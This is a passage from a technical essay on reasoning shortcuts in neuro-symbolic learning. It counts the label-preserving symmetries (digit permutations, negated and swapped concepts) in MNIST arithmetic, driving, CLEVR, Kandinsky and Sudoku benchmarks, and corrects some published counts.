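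Parity is also the only rule in this group that lets a network merge digits. The network could, for example, read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. In total, 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 maps give a shared network the right answers, and only 28,800 of these are permutations. Merging works because two digits of the same parity, such as 0 and 2, give the same answer with every partner. For equality, comparison, sums and products, any two different digits give different answers with at least one partner, so a network that merged them would get some labels wrong.

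### Absolute differences

A signed difference, d − e, determines the digits much as a sum does. The only other assignment that could preserve every difference would shift both networks' outputs by the same amount, but any such shift would again take some digits outside the range 0 to 9.

If the label drops the sign, one symmetry appears. For two equal digits the absolute difference is 0, so the two networks must agree on every digit and f = g. The condition is then

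|f(d) − f(e)| = |d − e|.

The digits 0 and 9 differ by 9, and the only values that far apart are 0 and 9 themselves. So f(0) is either 0 or 9:

- If f(0) = 0, every digit d must lie at distance d from 0, so f(d) = d.
- If f(0) = 9, every digit d must lie at distance d from 9, so f(d) = 9 − d.

The second map replaces each digit d with 9 − d. It turns a 4 and a 1 into a 5 and an 8, which are still 3 apart. The map is a symmetry whether there is one network or two.

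With only the digits 0 and 1, the absolute difference is the XOR rule from the two-bit example, and the reversal is the negation that swaps 0 and 1.

### Sums that wrap around

A sum modulo n is the remainder after dividing the sum by n. Modulo 10, this is the last digit of the sum, so 7 + 8 gives 5. The digits here run from 0 to n − 1, and we again assume that every pair occurs.

The derivation starts as it did for ordinary sums. Keeping e at 0 shows that f shifts every digit by some k and g shifts every digit by −k. But the digits now form a circle, in which 0 follows n − 1, so every shift still gives a valid digit and none is excluded. Two networks can therefore use any of n pairs of opposite shifts, including the pair with k = 0.

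A shared network must apply the same shift to both images, so k and −k must be equal modulo n, which means 2k must be divisible by n. If n is odd, only k = 0 works, and the rule determines every digit's value. If n is even, k = n/2 also works. Modulo 10, for example, a shared network can add 5 to every digit and keep only the last digit of the result. It then classifies a 4 and a 1 as a 9 and a 6, whose sum, 15, has the same last digit as 4 + 1.

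The same reasoning applies to m images. If they share a network, a shift by k changes the total by m × k, which must be a multiple of n. The number of shifts that satisfy this is the greatest common divisor of m and n. For five digits modulo 10, the five shifts are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If each image has its own network, the shifts only have to add up to a multiple of n, which leaves n^(m−1) combinations.

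### More information, more ambiguity

The rules can be compared by how much information their labels carry. The usual measure is entropy, the average information per label in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. These are the values if all 100 pairs are equally common:

| Label | Information per label | Symmetries, shared network | Symmetries, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
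| Product | 4.81 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 4.03 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Last digit of the sum | 3.32 bits | 2 | 10 |
| Absolute difference | 3.13 bits | 2 | 2 |
| Is the sum even? | 1.00 bits | 28,800 | 414,720,000 |
| Is the first digit larger? | 0.99 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Are the digits equal? | 0.47 bits | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |

A comparison fixes the value of every digit, although it carries slightly less information than the parity of the sum and less than a third as much as the sum's last digit or the absolute difference, none of which fixes every digit. More detailed labels help only if they break a symmetry. For example, the full sum includes the last digit but also shows whether the total passed 10, which excludes the shift by 5.

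### What makes the benchmark tasks ambiguous

Researchers test neuro-symbolic systems on several arithmetic tasks with MNIST digits. Some tasks are ambiguous because of their rule, and others because the training set leaves out pairs that would resolve the ambiguity. The standard definitions come from the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues and from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024), which describes rsbench.

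In MNIST-Addition, the task is to predict the sum of two digits shown in images. The version that Marconato and colleagues use has 42,000 training examples and covers all 100 digit pairs. If the system processes the images separately, neither the rule nor the data leaves any ambiguity. If one network processes both images together, the ambiguity comes from the rule, since many pairs have the same sum.

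In smaller versions, missing pairs can cause ambiguity even when a shared network reads each image separately. The training set has to cover enough pairs, and covering every sum from 0 to 18 doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that 2 and 4 occur only together, with the label 6. The other eight digits can still produce every sum, but the network can read the 2 as a 4 and the 4 as a 2, or both as 3. Bortolotti and colleagues write that exchanged digits are the only remaining problem once the training set covers all the sums, but this example shows that their condition is too weak.

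**MNIST-EvenOdd** also asks for a sum, but its training set contains only 16 of the 100 pairs. These are the following eight, each in both orders:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

Suppose a shared network reads 4 as 4 + t. To get the sums with 4 right, it must read 6 as 6 − t and 8 as 8 − t. The remaining two even sums force it to read 0 as t and 2 as 2 + t. All these values must lie between 0 and 9, so t can be any integer from 0 to 5, which gives six readings of the even digits. The odd digits also have six readings, in which 1 becomes 1 + s for some s from 0 to 5. No training pair mixes even and odd digits, so the two choices are independent and there are 6 × 6 = 36 readings.

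Marconato and colleagues give the number as 7 × 7 = 49, but this doesn't follow from their equations. They don't exclude 9 as a value for the digit 8, even though reading 8 as 9 would force the network to read 4 as 3, 6 as 7 and 0 as −1.

Only two of the 36 readings are one-to-one. One is the intended reading, and the other is the symmetry of the last digit, which adds 5 to every digit and drops any tens. This symmetry normally changes the full sum, but here every training pair has one digit below 5 and one digit of 5 or more. The first goes up by 5 and the second goes down by 5, so the sum stays the same. For instance, 4 and 8 become 9 and 3, which also add up to 12. The other 34 readings give different digits the same value. With t = 1, the network maps both 4 and 6 to 5.

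All this ambiguity comes from missing pairs. The training set has 6,720 examples, and a million more of the same 16 pairs would change nothing, but a single new pair would. If a 0 and a 1 appear with the label 1, then t + 1 + s = 1. Neither t nor s can be negative, so both are 0, and all 35 wrong readings are gone. (Another rsbench task, MNIST-Half, similarly restricts training to certain pairs of the digits 0 to 4.)

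MNIST-AddMul has even fewer pairs. Its training set contains 0 with 1, 0 with 2, and 1 with 3, and the label is the sum, the product or both. From the sums alone, a shared network can learn the intended digits, or it can read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. From the products alone, it must read 0 correctly, but it can swap 1 and 3 and read 2 as any digit, because 2 appears only with 0. That makes 20 readings if all ten digit values are available, while the published count of 8 allows only four values for the 2. The ambiguity again comes from the missing pairs, since either operation would determine the digits if all pairs occurred.

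**MNIST-XOR** uses pictures of 0s and 1s and asks whether the number of 1s is odd. In rsbench it is the default rule of a task called MNLogic, where users choose the number of bits. Marconato and colleagues use a version with three bits, given directly rather than as pictures. The ambiguity comes from the rule, which is a sum modulo 2, and its extent depends on the networks:

| Network design | Readings with three bits | Readings with four bits |
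|---|---|---|
| One shared network reads each bit | 1 | 2 |
| Each bit has its own network | 4 | 8 |

If each bit has its own network, any even number of the networks can negate their bits, whereas a shared network must negate all the bits or none. A network that reads all three bits together can use any of 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps and still get every label right, because four combinations of bits lead to each answer.

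rsbench includes a program that counts such readings before any training takes place. It reports 24 for three-bit XOR, because it also lets the bits trade places. Three bits have six possible orders, and each order allows the four negation patterns, so the total is 6 × 4 = 24, including the intended reading. Bortolotti and colleagues report that the count rises to 192 if the training set has only one example. The difference of 168 comes from missing data, whereas the 23 wrong readings that survive a complete training set come from the rule.

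**MNMath**, also from rsbench, generalizes addition to systems of equations. Users choose the equations, so its ambiguity depends on their choice. In one version, the input is eight digits and there are two yes-or-no outputs: whether the first two digits have the same sum as the next two, and whether the fifth and sixth have the same product as the last two.

The question about sums has a symmetry of its own. Because d + d = (d − 1) + (d + 1), a shared network must satisfy

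2f(d) = f(d − 1) + f(d + 1).

The values the network assigns to the digits therefore go up or down in equal steps, and ten different digits fit between 0 and 9 only if the steps are +1 or −1. The network can either read the digits correctly or reverse them, reading each digit d as 9 − d. The question about products rules out the reversal, because 1 × 4 and 2 × 2 are equal but the reversed digits give 8 × 5 = 40 and 7 × 7 = 49.

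Bortolotti and colleagues say that a network can solve this version by reading every digit as 4. That would make both equations true for every input, so it gives the right labels only if both equations really are true for every input in the training set. With a complete training set, the two equations together determine the value of every digit.

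## Traffic rules and other yes-or-no rules: negated, ignored and swapped concepts

A yes-or-no concept has only two values, so a network can permute them only by exchanging yes and no, whereas it can permute ten digit values in millions of ways. This makes the symmetries of yes-or-no rules simple enough for a complete theory. You can also work them out by hand for the driving benchmarks, which lets you check the field's standard example of a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights.

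### Negating several concepts at once

Write a combination of n yes-or-no concepts as a string of 0s and 1s, such as 101. A negation pattern is a string of the same length, with a 1 for every concept that the network negates. To apply a pattern, add it to the combination position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. The pattern 110, for example, turns 101 into 011. With ⊕ for this kind of addition, a pattern a is a symmetry of the rule b if

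b(c ⊕ a) = b(c) for every combination c.

In a parity rule such as the one in MNIST-XOR, negating any one concept reverses the answer, so the symmetries are the patterns that negate an even number of concepts. These are half of the 2ⁿ patterns, because switching whether the first concept is negated pairs each even pattern with an odd one. Parity on n inputs therefore has 2^(n−1) negation symmetries (524,288 for 20 inputs), including the one that changes nothing. No other kind of rule that depends on all its inputs has as many.

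### Why negation symmetries are easy to count

Applying two symmetries in turn always gives another symmetry. For negation patterns a and a′, this is the same as applying their sum, a ⊕ a′. A rule's negation symmetries therefore include every sum of their members, and they also include the all-zero string, so they form a vector space over the field with two elements, 0 and 1. This space has a basis of some k patterns, and each symmetry is the sum of a different subset of them. A rule therefore has 2^k negation symmetries, so it can have 1, 2, 4 or 8, for example, but not 3 or 6.

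The orbits are just as regular. If c ⊕ a = c, then a must be all zeros, so every symmetry except the identity changes every combination. It follows that different symmetries turn c into different combinations, and each orbit has exactly as many members as the group. (Permutations of digits don't behave like this. Exchanging 0 and 2 does nothing to a pair of 1s.)

Xu uses this to turn the unexplained share into a formula. Suppose a label has N solutions and g negation symmetries. Each solution shares its orbit with g − 1 of the N − 1 other solutions, so

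unexplained share = 1 − (g − 1) / (N − 1).

All orbits have g members, so N must be a multiple of g. A label with an odd number of solutions therefore has no negation symmetry except the identity.

An algebraic form of the rule also shows its symmetries. If we write the value 0 as +1 and the value 1 as −1, for both the concepts and the answer, every yes-or-no rule has a unique expression as a weighted sum of products of concepts. For two concepts s and t, parity is st, and "both are 1" is ½(1 + s + t − st). Negating a concept reverses its sign, so a pattern is a symmetry exactly when it negates an even number of concepts in every product in the sum. Parity has only one product, so every pattern that negates an even number of concepts is a symmetry. "Both are 1" includes s and t on their own, so neither can be negated. Xu proves the general statement and notes that cryptographers already know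 these symmetries as linear structures.

### When one orbit covers every solution

For yes-or-no concepts, Xu settles exactly when negations connect all the solutions of a label. They do so if and only if the solutions form a shifted linear subspace, meaning that you get all of them by adding one fixed string to every member of a vector space. The proof has two directions:

- Suppose all solutions lie in one orbit, and pick any solution c. The solutions are then the strings c ⊕ a for all symmetries a, and the symmetries form a vector space.
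- Suppose instead that the solutions are c ⊕ v for all v in a vector space V. Adding a member of V to a solution gives another solution, so every member of V is a symmetry. The symmetry v ⊕ w turns c ⊕ v into c ⊕ w, so all solutions lie in one orbit.

If you know the size of the symmetry group, you can check whether the solutions form a single orbit by comparing that size with the number of solutions. The two numbers are equal when there is only one orbit.

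For instance, the three-bit combinations with an odd number of 1s are 100, 010, 001 and 111. The group has four members, 000, 110, 101 and 011, and adding them to 100 produces all four solutions, so the unexplained share is 0%. Removing 111 changes the rule to "exactly one is 1" and leaves three solutions. Because three is odd, only the identity remains in the group, and the unexplained share rises to 100%.

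Other rules fall in between. For example, the four-input rule "the first two match, or the last two are both 1" has 10 solutions, and negating the first two inputs is a symmetry. The group cannot have four members because 10 is not a multiple of 4, so the solutions form five orbits of two, and the share is 1 − 1/9, or about 89%.

Shifted linear subspaces are the solution sets of systems of parity equations, and few rules have this form. With three inputs, 51 of the 255 possible nonempty solution sets qualify, and with four inputs, 307 of 65,535 do. Xu generated 36 random logical formulas with MNLogic's recipe and, as expected from these counts, negations did not connect all the solutions of any of them. The average unexplained share was 94.55%.

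A well-known method for testing whether language models represent truth has the same kind of ambiguity. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, without telling it which statements are true. The loss is lowest for probes that are confident and give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. A perfect probe thus assigns 1 to one of the two and 0 to the other. Swapping true and false everywhere gives another perfect probe, and the loss cannot determine which of the two marks the true statements. Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe with a perfect loss tracks that property instead of truth. Adding a rule for "and" would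 rule out the swap of true and false. If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false. After the swap, A is false and B is true, but "A and B" is true, which violates the rule. The data must include pairs with exactly one true statement, because pairs that are both true or both false still obey the rule after the swap.

### Rules where each concept has one direction

In a monotone rule, turning an input on never turns the output off. "Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" is monotone because adding a hazard never makes it right to drive on. Monotone rules have no negation symmetries except on concepts that never affect the answer.

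To prove this, suppose a symmetry negates the concepts in some set A, and fix any values for the other concepts. The symmetry changes A from all 0s to all 1s, so the rule gives the same answer in these two cases. You can reach any other setting of A from all 0s by turning some concepts on, and then reach all 1s by turning on the rest. The answer can't go down along the way and is the same at both ends, so it never changes, which means the concepts in A have no effect on it.

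The proof also covers concepts that only count against the output. If a green light can only be a reason not to stop, replacing it with the concept "no green light" makes the rule monotone. This doesn't change which negation patterns are symmetries, so the result holds for any rule where each concept has a fixed direction. Parity is the opposite extreme, since whether a 1 turns the answer on or off always depends on the other inputs.

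Results from the counting program in rsbench match this. For the rule "all three are 1", Bortolotti and colleagues report 6 groundings that fit a complete training set, which is the number of ways to order three inputs. None of them involves a negation, unlike most of the 24 groundings for three-bit parity.

### Concepts that never affect the answer

A formula can mention a concept without depending on it. "Stop if there is a red light, or if there is a red light and a pedestrian" mentions pedestrians, but the second condition adds nothing to the first, so the pedestrian concept is an ignored input. Finding ignored inputs in a long formula can be very hard.

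Negating an ignored input is always a symmetry, but the network has much more freedom than that suggests. It could also report a pedestrian in every picture, in none, or whenever it rains. In a system that adds up probabilities, the label's probability doesn't depend on the ignored concept's probability, so the labels provide no training signal for that concept.

Fuzzy systems can treat the redundant rule differently. According to Marconato and colleagues, Logic Tensor Networks by default compute the truth value of "a or b" as a + b − ab. Suppose "red light" has a truth value of 0.5, and "and" multiplies truth values. The redundant rule then gives 0.5 if the value for "pedestrian" is 0, but 0.75 if it is 1. If the right label is "stop", training will push the pedestrian value up, whether or not the picture shows a pedestrian.

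### Swapping two concepts

A swap exchanges two concepts. It makes no difference when both are present or both are absent, so you only need to check the cases where exactly one is present. If the rule gives the same answer whichever one it is, for all values of the other concepts, the swap is a symmetry. "Stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" passes this test, because either one alone means stop. For "or", "and", parity and "at least k of n", every pair of inputs passes, so all n! permutations of the n inputs are symmetries.

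Swaps lack the regularity of negations because they leave some combinations unchanged. In the pedestrian example, a pedestrian alone and a red light alone form one orbit, and the combination of both is its own orbit.

Reading each image separately prevents digit swaps, but that doesn't work for driving because all the concepts come from the same picture. Even if each concept has its own network, the network named "pedestrian" can learn to detect red lights.

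### The driving rule

BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA, both part of rsbench, use the same concepts and rules. BDD-OIA has real dashcam pictures, 16,082 of them for training, and SDD-OIA has computer-generated traffic scenes. For each picture, the system must determine which of four actions are right: stop, drive forward, turn left and turn right. As Bortolotti and colleagues and Marconato and colleagues describe them, the rules are roughly these:

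- Stop if there is a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle, which can be a car, a pedestrian, a rider or something else.
- Drive forward if there is a green light, if there is traffic to follow or if the road is clear, unless there is a reason to stop.
- Turn left if there is a left lane, a green light for the left lane or traffic to follow on the left, unless the left lane is missing, blocked or behind a solid line. The rule for turning right is the same.

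The benchmarks list 21 concepts, but the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle, so only 20 can vary freely. Xu took the rules from the program code and checked all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The check showed that "forward" is the exact negation of "stop", so only 8 of the 16 conceivable sets of actions can occur as labels.

Each of the eight labels has exactly two negation symmetries: the identity and the negation of "follow", the concept for traffic to follow straight ahead. "Follow" appears in the rule for driving forward, but it is an ignored input. If there is no reason to stop, there is no obstacle, so the road is clear, and a clear road is enough for driving forward. The result on fixed directions rules out other negation symmetries because all 19 other concepts matter and none counts for an action in one scene and against it in another.

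The same symmetry works for every label, so it is a symmetry of the whole rule set, and no label can determine all 20 concepts, even for a single picture.

"Follow" is an ignored input only if the system computes "clear" from the obstacles. Marconato and colleagues count the combinations for a version where "clear" can vary on its own. In that version, seven combinations lead to "forward": those with no reason to stop and at least one of green light, follow and clear. If none of the concepts is present, the system chooses neither "forward" nor "stop". "Follow" matters in this version because it can be the only reason to drive on.

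### Why nearly every pair is unexplained

The 20 concepts fall into three separate groups. Eight concern what is in front of the car, and 250 of their 256 combinations mean "stop". Six concern the left side, where 7 of the 64 combinations allow a turn, and six concern the right side, with the same numbers. Multiplying these counts gives the number of solutions for each label. With g = 2, the unexplained share is 1 − 1/(N − 1), which reproduces all of Xu's measurements:

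| Label | Solutions | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, no turn | 250 × 57 × 57 = 812,250 | 99.9999% |
| Stop, one turn (two labels) | 250 × 57 × 7 = 99,750 each | 99.9990% |
| Stop, both turns | 250 × 7 × 7 = 12,250 | 99.9918% |
| Forward, no turn | 6 × 57 × 57 = 19,494 | 99.9949% |
| Forward, one turn (two labels) | 6 × 57 × 7 = 2,394 each | 99.9582% |
| Forward, both turns | 6 × 7 × 7 = 294 | 99.6587% |

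The percentages look dramatic only because the group has just two members and each label has hundreds or thousands of solutions. They differ between rows only because the number of combinations leading to each label varies.

### A red light next to a green one

The 6 in the table suggests an exception that is missing from the rule as Bortolotti and colleagues print it. Under that rule, a red light always means "stop", so the car could drive forward only if there were no red light, no stop sign and no obstacle. "Green light" and "follow" could still take either value, which would give four combinations. The green light would also be an ignored input, so the group would have four members instead of two.

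Xu's numbers fit a rule in which a green light cancels a red one:

stop = (red light and no green light), or stop sign, or car, or pedestrian, or rider, or other obstacle.

Without a stop sign or an obstacle, the car can now drive forward in three cases: no light, only a green light, or both a red and a green light. "Follow" can be on or off in each case, so there are six combinations. A single traffic light normally doesn't show red and green together, but a picture can contain more than one traffic light.

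Xu also repeated the calculation without combinations that look impossible. These were a red light together with a green one, a lane that is both present and missing, and a green light for a turning lane that doesn't exist. The number of solutions fell by factors of 2.6 to 6.7, but the unexplained shares stayed between 96.97% and 99.9993%. Impossible scenes are therefore not why the shares are so high.

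However, leaving them out changes the symmetries. If red and green never appear together, the car drives forward only when there is no red light, whether or not there is a green one. "Green light" therefore becomes a second ignored input for the four "forward" labels, and their group doubles to four members. For "forward" with both turns, 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 solutions remain, and the formula gives 1 − 3/99 = 96.97%, the lowest share that Xu found. For the "stop" labels, the group still has two members, because adding a green light to a red one produces an excluded combination. The whole rule set therefore gains no symmetry. A network that negated "green light" everywhere would classify a red light as red and green together, and the car would drive on.

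### Pedestrians mistaken for red lights

Swapping pedestrians and red lights is an exact symmetry of the simple rule that says to stop for either. Under the rule in the benchmark code, as far as the counts reveal it, the green light spoils the swap. These are the relevant cases if there is no other hazard:

| Scene | Right action | Reading after the swap | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, no light | Stop | Red light | Stop |
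| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Pedestrian and green light | Stop | Red and green light | Forward |
| Red and green light | Forward | Pedestrian and green light | Stop |

The swap gives the wrong action in the last two scenes, with or without traffic to follow. These make up 4 of the 256 combinations of front concepts, or about 1.6%. Excluding scenes with both lights removes the last row but not the one above it, because a pedestrian can be on the road at a green light. Training on such scenes penalizes the swap, and a car that had learned the swap would keep driving toward the pedestrian.

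A network that receives the whole image can still confuse pedestrians with red lights without making a wrong decision. Whenever there is a pedestrian, it can report a red light, no pedestrian and no green light. It therefore always stops for pedestrians, and it labels all other scenes correctly. This isn't a symmetry, because the network gives different scenes the same labels.

Five of the hazards are exactly interchangeable: stop signs, cars, pedestrians, riders and other obstacles. Any one of them means "stop" whatever the lights show, so all 5! = 120 orderings work. A network that exchanged pedestrians and stop signs would be a better example of a swap than the usual one. For each turn, the three reasons in favor are also interchangeable, and so are the three reasons against, which gives 3! × 3! = 36 orderings per turn. The rule therefore allows 120 × 36 × 36 = 155,520 rearrangements of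 concepts.

The two lights have their own symmetry, which combines a swap with two negations. "Red light" means "no green light", and "green light" means "no red light". If the picture shows exactly one of the lights, the network identifies it correctly. If the picture shows neither, the network reports both, and the car still drives forward unless there is another reason to stop.

Swaps explain few of the alternative readings. Combining all 155,520 rearrangements with the negation of "follow" lowers the unexplained share from 99.66% to 95.31% for "forward" with both turns, and from 99.9999% to 99.91% for "stop" without a turn. The share stays high mainly because rearranging concepts never changes how many are present. It can turn a pedestrian into a rider, but not into a rider and a car, although both readings mean "stop". The usual confusion, mistaking a lone pedestrian for a red light,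 also remains unexplained. The car still stops, but no negation or swap in the benchmark's rule turns one reading into the other.

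## Visual reasoning rules: matching attributes, object order and Sudoku grids

The rules in many visual reasoning tasks depend only on whether things are the same or different, for instance whether two objects have the same color or whether a row of a Sudoku grid repeats a digit. Unlike the driving rules, which refer to particular concepts such as red lights, these rules never refer to a particular value, so the labels cannot determine which value is which.

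### Rules that only compare

Let c1 and c2 be the colors of two objects, and let π be any permutation of the colors. Because π is one-to-one, π(c1) = π(c2) exactly when c1 = c2. Renaming the colors in every object therefore doesn't change whether two colors match, so it doesn't change the answer for any rule built from these comparisons using "and", "or" and "not". With k colors, such a rule has at least k! symmetries.

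The CLE4EVR rule requires two objects to match in color, shape and material. Its 24 symmetries are the ways of renaming its two colors, three shapes and two materials, and they join all 12 matching combinations into one orbit. As with the question of whether two digits are equal, a network learns from the labels to tell the two colors apart, but it cannot learn which one is red, however many labeled scenes it is trained on.

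The count of 24 assumes that the network reads each attribute separately. If it reads a whole object at once, there are 12 kinds of object, and the rule depends only on whether both objects are of the same kind. Any of the 12! = 479,001,600 permutations of the kinds then gives the right labels. For example, the network could swap red metal cubes with blue rubber stars and read everything else correctly. Its output "red" would then no longer correspond to any one color.

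Bortolotti and colleagues describe a slightly different default rule, in which at least two objects must share a color and a shape, whatever their material. They write that once all colors and shapes have appeared in training, the only remaining shortcuts assign one object's attributes to another. This overlooks shortcuts that rename the colors or shapes themselves. With the ten colors and ten shapes they list, a network can permute the colors and the shapes in 10! × 10! ways, about 13 trillion, without changing any label.

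The single orbit in CLE4EVR also covers only the scenes where the objects match. In the other 132 combinations, at least one of the three attributes differs. These combinations have seven patterns of matching and differing attributes. No renaming can change the pattern, so they form seven orbits, and 84.94% of their pairs are unexplained. For example, a network could misread two objects that differ only in color as differing only in shape and still predict the right label.

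### Which two of three objects match

A Kandinsky picture shows three objects, each a circle, square or triangle in red, yellow or blue. In the version that Xu analyzed, two objects must match in both color and shape, and the third must have a different shape but can be any color.

There are three ways to choose the matching pair, 3 × 3 = 9 ways to choose its shape and color, and 2 × 3 = 6 ways to choose the third object's. That makes 3 × 9 × 6 = 162 solutions. The rule only compares shapes and colors, so all 3! × 3! = 36 ways of renaming them are symmetries. Xu's exhaustive search found no others, even when each object could have its own permutations.

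Two properties of a solution never change under these symmetries: which objects match, and whether the third object has the same color as the pair. This gives six orbits:

| Matching objects | Third object has the pair's color | Third object has another color |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 18 solutions | 36 solutions |
| 1 and 3 | 18 solutions | 36 solutions |
| 2 and 3 | 18 solutions | 36 solutions |

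The two solutions lie in different orbits in 10,692 of the 13,041 pairs, so symmetries leave 81.99% of the pairs unexplained. Symmetries account for at most 35 of the 161 alternatives to any intended solution.

If all objects share the same permutations, it is clear why the matching pair cannot change, since objects that match still match after the renaming. With separate permutations for each object, the reason is less obvious. A relabelling could then break the match between objects 1 and 2 in one picture and create a match between 1 and 3. However, it has to work for all 162 solutions, and Xu proves that this is impossible:

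1. Start with a solution where objects 1 and 2 match. The third object's color is free, so there are three solutions that differ only in that color.
2. A relabelling turns them into three readings that also differ only in the third object's color, which again takes all three values. All three readings must satisfy the rule.
3. If objects 1 and 2 no longer matched, the third object would have to match one of them. Only one color lets it match object 1, and only one lets it match object 2.
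4. At most two of the three readings could then satisfy the rule, so objects 1 and 2 must still match.

The free color is needed to fix which two objects match. If all objects had the same color, the rule would only test whether exactly two of the three shapes are alike. If the shapes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, their sum is a multiple of 3 exactly when all three are the same or all three are different, so the rule depends only on the sum modulo 3. If each object has its own shape reader, the second reader can add 1 and the third can subtract 1 without changing that sum. The shapes 0, 0, 1 then become 0, 1, 0, and the matching pair moves from the first and second objects to the first and third. Xu's enumeration confirms that the orbits merge with one color and that the matching pair is fixed with two or three.

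A network that can assign objects to positions can also change the matching pair by reordering the objects. The three objects have six possible orders, which raises the number of symmetries to 36 × 6 = 216 and merges the six orbits into two. One orbit contains the 54 solutions where the third object has the pair's color, and the other contains the remaining 108. The unexplained share falls to 54 × 108 / 13,041 = 44.72%. This share remains because neither renaming nor reordering can change whether the third object has the pair's color.

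Kand-Logic, the version of this task in rsbench, has another default rule. Bortolotti and colleagues define the label as positive if all pictures in the input contain the same number of different colors or the same number of different shapes. Only these counts matter, so a network could use one set of color names in the first picture and another in the second. It could also report colors as shapes and shapes as colors throughout, because the rule treats the two attributes alike and each has three values.

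### Rules that mention particular values

CLEVR-Hans3, a collection of rendered scenes that Stammer and colleagues published in 2021, has rules that do mention values. Its scenes belong to three classes, each of which requires two particular kinds of object. Xu analyzed each rule for two objects, either of which can be of either kind, so each rule is an "or" with two branches. For class 0, for example, either the first object is the cube and the second is the cylinder, or the other way round.

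| Class | Required objects | Solutions | Orbits | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A large cube and a large cylinder | 512 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | 256 | 4 | 75.29% |
| 2 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | 8 | 1 | 0% |

In class 0, exchanging "cube" and "cylinder" for both objects swaps the two branches. Colors and materials are unconstrained, so each object's reader can permute them in any way, which connects all the solutions within a branch. Class 2 works similarly, except that the network must exchange large with small and blue with yellow at the same time.

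Class 1 has no such exchange because the cube must be metal while the sphere can be metal or rubber. If a network swapped cubes and spheres, a metal cube with a rubber sphere would become a metal sphere with a rubber cube, which the rule doesn't allow. It also can't exchange metal and rubber, because the cube would become rubber. So no symmetry changes which object is the sphere or what the sphere is made of, and these two properties divide the solutions into four orbits of 64.

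Xu had predicted that all three classes would have several orbits, because Kandinsky's rule is also an "or" and has six. The prediction failed for classes 0 and 2, the only misses among the 15 predictions Xu recorded before measuring. Xu then proved that an "or" rule has a single orbit if symmetries of the whole rule connect all the solutions within one branch and can also turn that branch into each of the others. Symmetries can then take any solution to any other by mapping the first into that branch, moving it within the branch, and mapping the result to the second. Kandinsky's rule fails this condition because its branches differ in which objects match, and renaming values can't change that.

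Mentioning a value in a rule does not always fix its meaning. Class 0 mentions both "cube" and "cylinder", but it treats them the same way, so a network trained only on this class could exchange them. It could not exchange "large" and "small", because only large objects count. Combining the classes removes most of the remaining ambiguity:

- Class 1 mentions cubes but not cylinders, so it rules out exchanging the two.
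- Classes 0 and 1 fix the sizes, and once the sizes are fixed, class 2 also fixes blue and yellow.
- Class 1 fixes metal, and therefore rubber.

If one network reads each attribute in all objects, the only symmetries left are the 6! = 720 permutations of the six colors that appear in no rule.

### Grids without repeated digits

A Latin square is a grid in which every row and every column contains each digit exactly once. Sudoku adds the same requirement for boxes, which are 2×2 blocks in a 4×4 grid and 3×3 blocks in the usual 9×9 grid. These rules only require certain cells to differ, so every permutation of the digits keeps a valid grid valid. A 4×4 Sudoku therefore has at least 4! = 24 symmetries.

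It has no more than that, even if each cell can have its own permutation. Take two cells in the same row, and suppose a relabelling turns a 3 in the first cell into a 1. No digit other than 3 in the second cell can then become a 1, because the row would contain two 1s. But some digit in the second cell has to become a 1, so it must be the 3. The same argument works for every digit, so the two cells have the same permutation. It also works for columns and boxes, which connect all the cells. (It relies on the fact that two cells in a row can hold any two different digits, which Xu checked by computer for the grids below.)

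A 4×4 Sudoku has 288 valid grids. You can rename the digits of any grid so that its top row reads 1, 2, 3, 4. There are 12 valid grids with that top row, and renaming digits cannot turn one of them into another, because it would change the top row. The 24 possible renamings therefore divide the 288 grids into 12 orbits of 24 grids each.

| Grid | Solutions | Symmetries | Orbits | Unexplained share |
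|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row of three cells | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0% |
| 3×3 Latin square | 12 | 6 | 2 | 54.55% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 288 | 24 | 12 | 91.99% |
| 4×4 Latin square | 576 | 24 | 24 | 96.00% |

Permuting the digits of a valid 9×9 Sudoku grid produces only 9! = 362,880 of the roughly 6.67 × 10²¹ valid grids.

Despite these large shares, a shared digit reader can only rename digits. It must give different digits different values to turn valid grids into valid grids, so it has exactly 24 options for the 4×4 Sudoku. The other 264 grids matter for a network that reads the whole board at once, since it could output any valid grid for any valid board.

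### Learning digits from Sudoku boards

Researchers use the name "visual Sudoku" for two tasks, and only the classification task leaves the digits ambiguous. Its input is a full board of digit images, and its label indicates whether the board is valid. In the completion task, the images show only the clues, and the labels are the digits in the remaining cells. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) evaluates both tasks with 9×9 boards.

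Its training set for classification contains only valid boards. If all cells share a digit reader, adding invalid boards would not reduce the ambiguity, because valid boards already narrow the readings down to the 362,880 permutations of the digits, and an invalid board stays invalid when its digits are renamed. If each cell had its own network, however, training on valid boards alone would also allow each network to output a fixed digit regardless of its image, so that together the networks produced the same valid grid for every board.

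*Softened Symbol Grounding for Neuro-symbolic Systems* (2024) uses the symmetry during training. Its method searches for readings of a 4×4 board that fit the rules, and the paper notes that swapping any two digits is an easy way to get from one solution to another. It also counts how many training boards the network grounds correctly, but it treats any reading that satisfies the Sudoku rules as correct, so a network that consistently swaps 1s and 2s also passes.

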